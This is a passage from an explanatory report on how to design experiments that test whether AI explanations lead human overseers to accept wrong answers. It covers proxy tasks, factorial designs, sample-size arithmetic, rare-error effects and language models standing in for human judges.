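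### Ratings and prediction tasks are poor substitutes

Researchers often use measures that are easier to collect than decisions, such as asking people how much they trust the AI or giving them a proxy task in which they predict what it will say. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether either measure shows which explanation leads to better decisions.

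The question was whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in a photographed meal. A simulated AI explained its verdict with either a list of the main ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of similar meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict, while in the real task 65 others saw its advice and decided for themselves. Each person saw both kinds of explanation. The rate at which people accepted wrong advice is calculated from the reported accuracy.

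| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Real task: trust (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Real task: accuracy with right advice | 81% | 78% |
| Real task: wrong advice accepted | 52% | 37% |

Prediction scores showed no difference between the explanations, but people accepted considerably more wrong advice with the ingredient list (p = 0.01). People who made real decisions also trusted the AI more when it gave the list, and 63% preferred the list. A team that chose its interface from those ratings would have picked the one with which people accepted more wrong advice. Each person saw only about three pieces of wrong advice with each explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

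They suspect that the proxy task misleads because it forces people to study explanations they would otherwise skim. Asking people to think aloud may do the same. When 11 people talked through the real task, 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people in the proxy task had. Requiring judges to justify each decision could therefore make an interface look safer than it is in ordinary use.

This experiment also had groups with no AI and with unexplained advice. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice alone, and 74% with advice and explanations. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done just as well by accepting all its advice.

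### Sixteen versions of the same wrong answer

To find out which property of a crisp, sparse explanation affects overtrust, researchers can use a factorial design, in which they test every combination of the properties. If length, number of factors cited, expressed certainty and ease of checking each have two versions, there are 16 combinations.

| Property | One version | Other version | Held constant |
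|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 words | 120 words | The facts given |
| Number of factors | Clause 9 | Clause 9, the deposit and the payment record | Word count |
| Expressed certainty | "This settles the question" | "This probably settles the question" | Everything else in the text |
| Ease of checking | Clause numbers only | A button that opens every clause about notice | The whole text |

Length and number of factors are the hardest to separate, because a 120-word text about clause 9 alone needs padding, such as restating the clause in other words, and the padding must not add a hedge or a new fact. Before the experiment, a separate group should read the texts and list the reasons in each, and another group should be timed as they try to check the answers. If the button does not save them time, the design isn't varying ease of checking.

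Every wrong answer should appear in all 16 versions, each shown to different people, so that no version gets the easier errors, as may have happened in Friedman and colleagues' experiment. With forty wrong answers, the result would depend much less on any one of them. Judges also need to see right answers in the same versions, because a version that made them reject everything would otherwise appear to help them catch every error. Each judge should see only one version, to avoid the contrast between answers with and without explanations that complicated Kim and colleagues' experiment.

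None of the 16 texts mentions clause 3, so the design cannot show what happens when an explanation includes the fact that refutes the answer. Testing this requires one more group, whose text is the same length but mentions clause 3 instead of the deposit and the payment record.

### How many judges it takes

Suppose judges accept 40% of wrong outputs in one condition, and researchers want to detect a rise to 50% in another. They usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The z values for those standards are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of independent judgements per condition is

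n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² ≈ 385

Two judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people accept nearly everything and others very little. If each person judges m wrong outputs, and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of r, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With two wrong outputs per person and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1.2, so the study needs about 462 judgements, or 231 people, per condition.

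| Wrong outputs per person | People per condition | Outputs each person reviews if half are wrong | Outputs each person reviews if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 231 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 154 | 8 | 80 |
| 8 | 116 | 16 | 160 |

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that a pilot should check. If it is correct, the study needs at least 77 people no matter how many wrong outputs each person judges, because differences between people would still limit the precision.

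Sixteen separate groups of 231 would need 3,696 people. The factorial design needs far fewer because every participant contributes to the test of each property. For example, half see short texts and half see long ones, whatever else varies. About 462 people, or 29 for each combination, are enough to test each of the four properties. The group that sees no explanation and the group that sees an empty one would add 231 people each. Testing whether one property changes the effect of another takes more people. Researchers would need about 1,850 to detect whether brevity raised overreliance by 10 points more when answers were hard to check than when they were easy to check.

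Most studies fall well short of this. With 25 people per condition and a correlation of 0.2, Palod and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in overreliance only if it was about 25 points or more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was not significant. The reported confidence interval is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 32% to about 44%, so the explanations could have raised overreliance by as much as 8 points.

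### When errors are rare

A test in which half the outputs are wrong may show people far more errors than ordinary use, where an overseer may see one in twenty outputs, or one in several hundred. However, the higher rate means that each person judges more wrong outputs. Palod and colleagues chose it deliberately, reasoning that if the AI were nearly always right, every kind of explanation would seem to work.

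*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this choice can affect a result. The researchers asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. On the AI's advice, people corrected 30% of their wrong first answers without highlighted words and 39% with them. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, people kept their answer about 70% of the time with or without highlights.

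With highlights, people were right about 56% of the reviews, better than the 50% they would have got by always following the AI. On an ordinary mix of reviews, always following the AI would have given 86%. If people had behaved the same way on that mix, and were equally good unaided at reviews the AI got right and wrong, they would have scored about 67%, or 19 points less than by always following the AI.

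Behaviour probably also changes with the error rate. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new diagram, which paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People became more cautious, but much less than the errors warranted. If they had expected the same success rates to continue and had not minded risk, their bids would have fallen from 45 cents after one error to 25 after five.

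Research on visual search suggests that people also become worse at noticing errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments indicated that much of this increase came from people becoming less willing to say that they had found something. Checking a lease takes more reasoning than finding a hammer, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But both lines of research suggest that tests in which half the outputs are wrong underestimate overreliance.

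A practical compromise is to run all 16 versions with frequent errors, then repeat the most important comparisons with 5% of outputs wrong. To see two wrong outputs at that rate, each judge would have to review 40 leases, which would take a day or more. At an error rate of 1%, each would have to review 200.

### Real mistakes, real work and practice

Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI. Simulation lets researchers control which outputs are wrong, but planted errors, like the contradictions in Friedman and colleagues' experiment, can be easier to catch than real ones. It would be better to collect real mistakes from the model overseers will use, have experts confirm them, and then vary the explanations. Judges should also resemble the eventual overseers, but 20 of the 22 studies used members of the public or other novices. Few studies could recruit 231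 property lawyers per condition, so it makes sense to have each expert judge more wrong outputs.

The evidence on how pressure at work affects the result is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that earlier research on time limits was inconclusive, perhaps because their effect depends on the task. Bonuses for accuracy had mixed effects in the maze and fact-checking experiments. Researchers therefore can't adjust the results of a relaxed, low-stakes test by assuming that busy professionals will do better or worse. They could give half the judges the time limit and penalties for mistakes that overseers would face, and see whether the difference between explanations changes.

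Results from a single session may also not predict what judges do after a month. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. An obvious error on the first lease could make a judge wary for the rest of the session, so researchers should randomize where it appears. To study longer-term use, they could assign each person to one interface for several weeks and add a few known errors to their normal work, removing them before anyone acts on the answers. Airport security already tests its screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

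### Language models in place of judges

Testing with human judges is expensive, which makes language models appealing as judges. The Google DeepMind study of debate made around five million calls to language models, far more than anyone could pay people to match. Working at that scale lets researchers compare many protocols quickly, but these studies measure how the judging models respond to arguments. The DeepMind researchers suggested studies with human judges as a next step.

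Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether models reproduce people's reliance on AI. In an earlier experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use the rest or look up the answer themselves. Depending on the subject area, they used the AI's answer 83% to 90% of the time when the opening sounded certain and 6% to 15% when it sounded doubtful. The most accurate model missed these rates by 22.5 points on average, more than twice the effect that the factorial design aims to detect. Its predictions of the differences between subject areas were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by 4.6. These were open models from 2024 or earlier. Current models may do better, but only a comparison with people could show that.

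Models can also produce effects that people don't show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A test with models could therefore appear to confirm that short explanations mislead, even if they make no difference to human judges.

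Models are still useful for finding faults in a planned experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to test drafts that people will later answer, which could reveal, say, that a supposedly neutral padding sentence sounds like a hedge. They can also make a human study more precise if researchers correct their answers with human data:

corrected rate = model's rate on all items + (human rate − model's rate on the items both judged)

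Suppose a model standing in for human judges accepts 60% of wrong outputs with hedged reasons and 75% with confident ones, an apparent effect of 15 points. On a random sample of the hedged items, the model accepts 58% and people accept 44%, so subtracting the 14-point gap from 60% gives a corrected rate of 46%. On a sample of the confident items, the model accepts 76% and people accept 52%, so subtracting the 24-point gap from 75% gives 51%, and the effect shrinks to 5 points. If the researchers had collected human judgements only for hedged reasons and subtracted 14 points from both rates, they would still have reported a 15-point effect. Kim (2026) shows in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* how to calculate how many human ratings such a study needs, and recommends collecting more of them where the model predicts people poorly.
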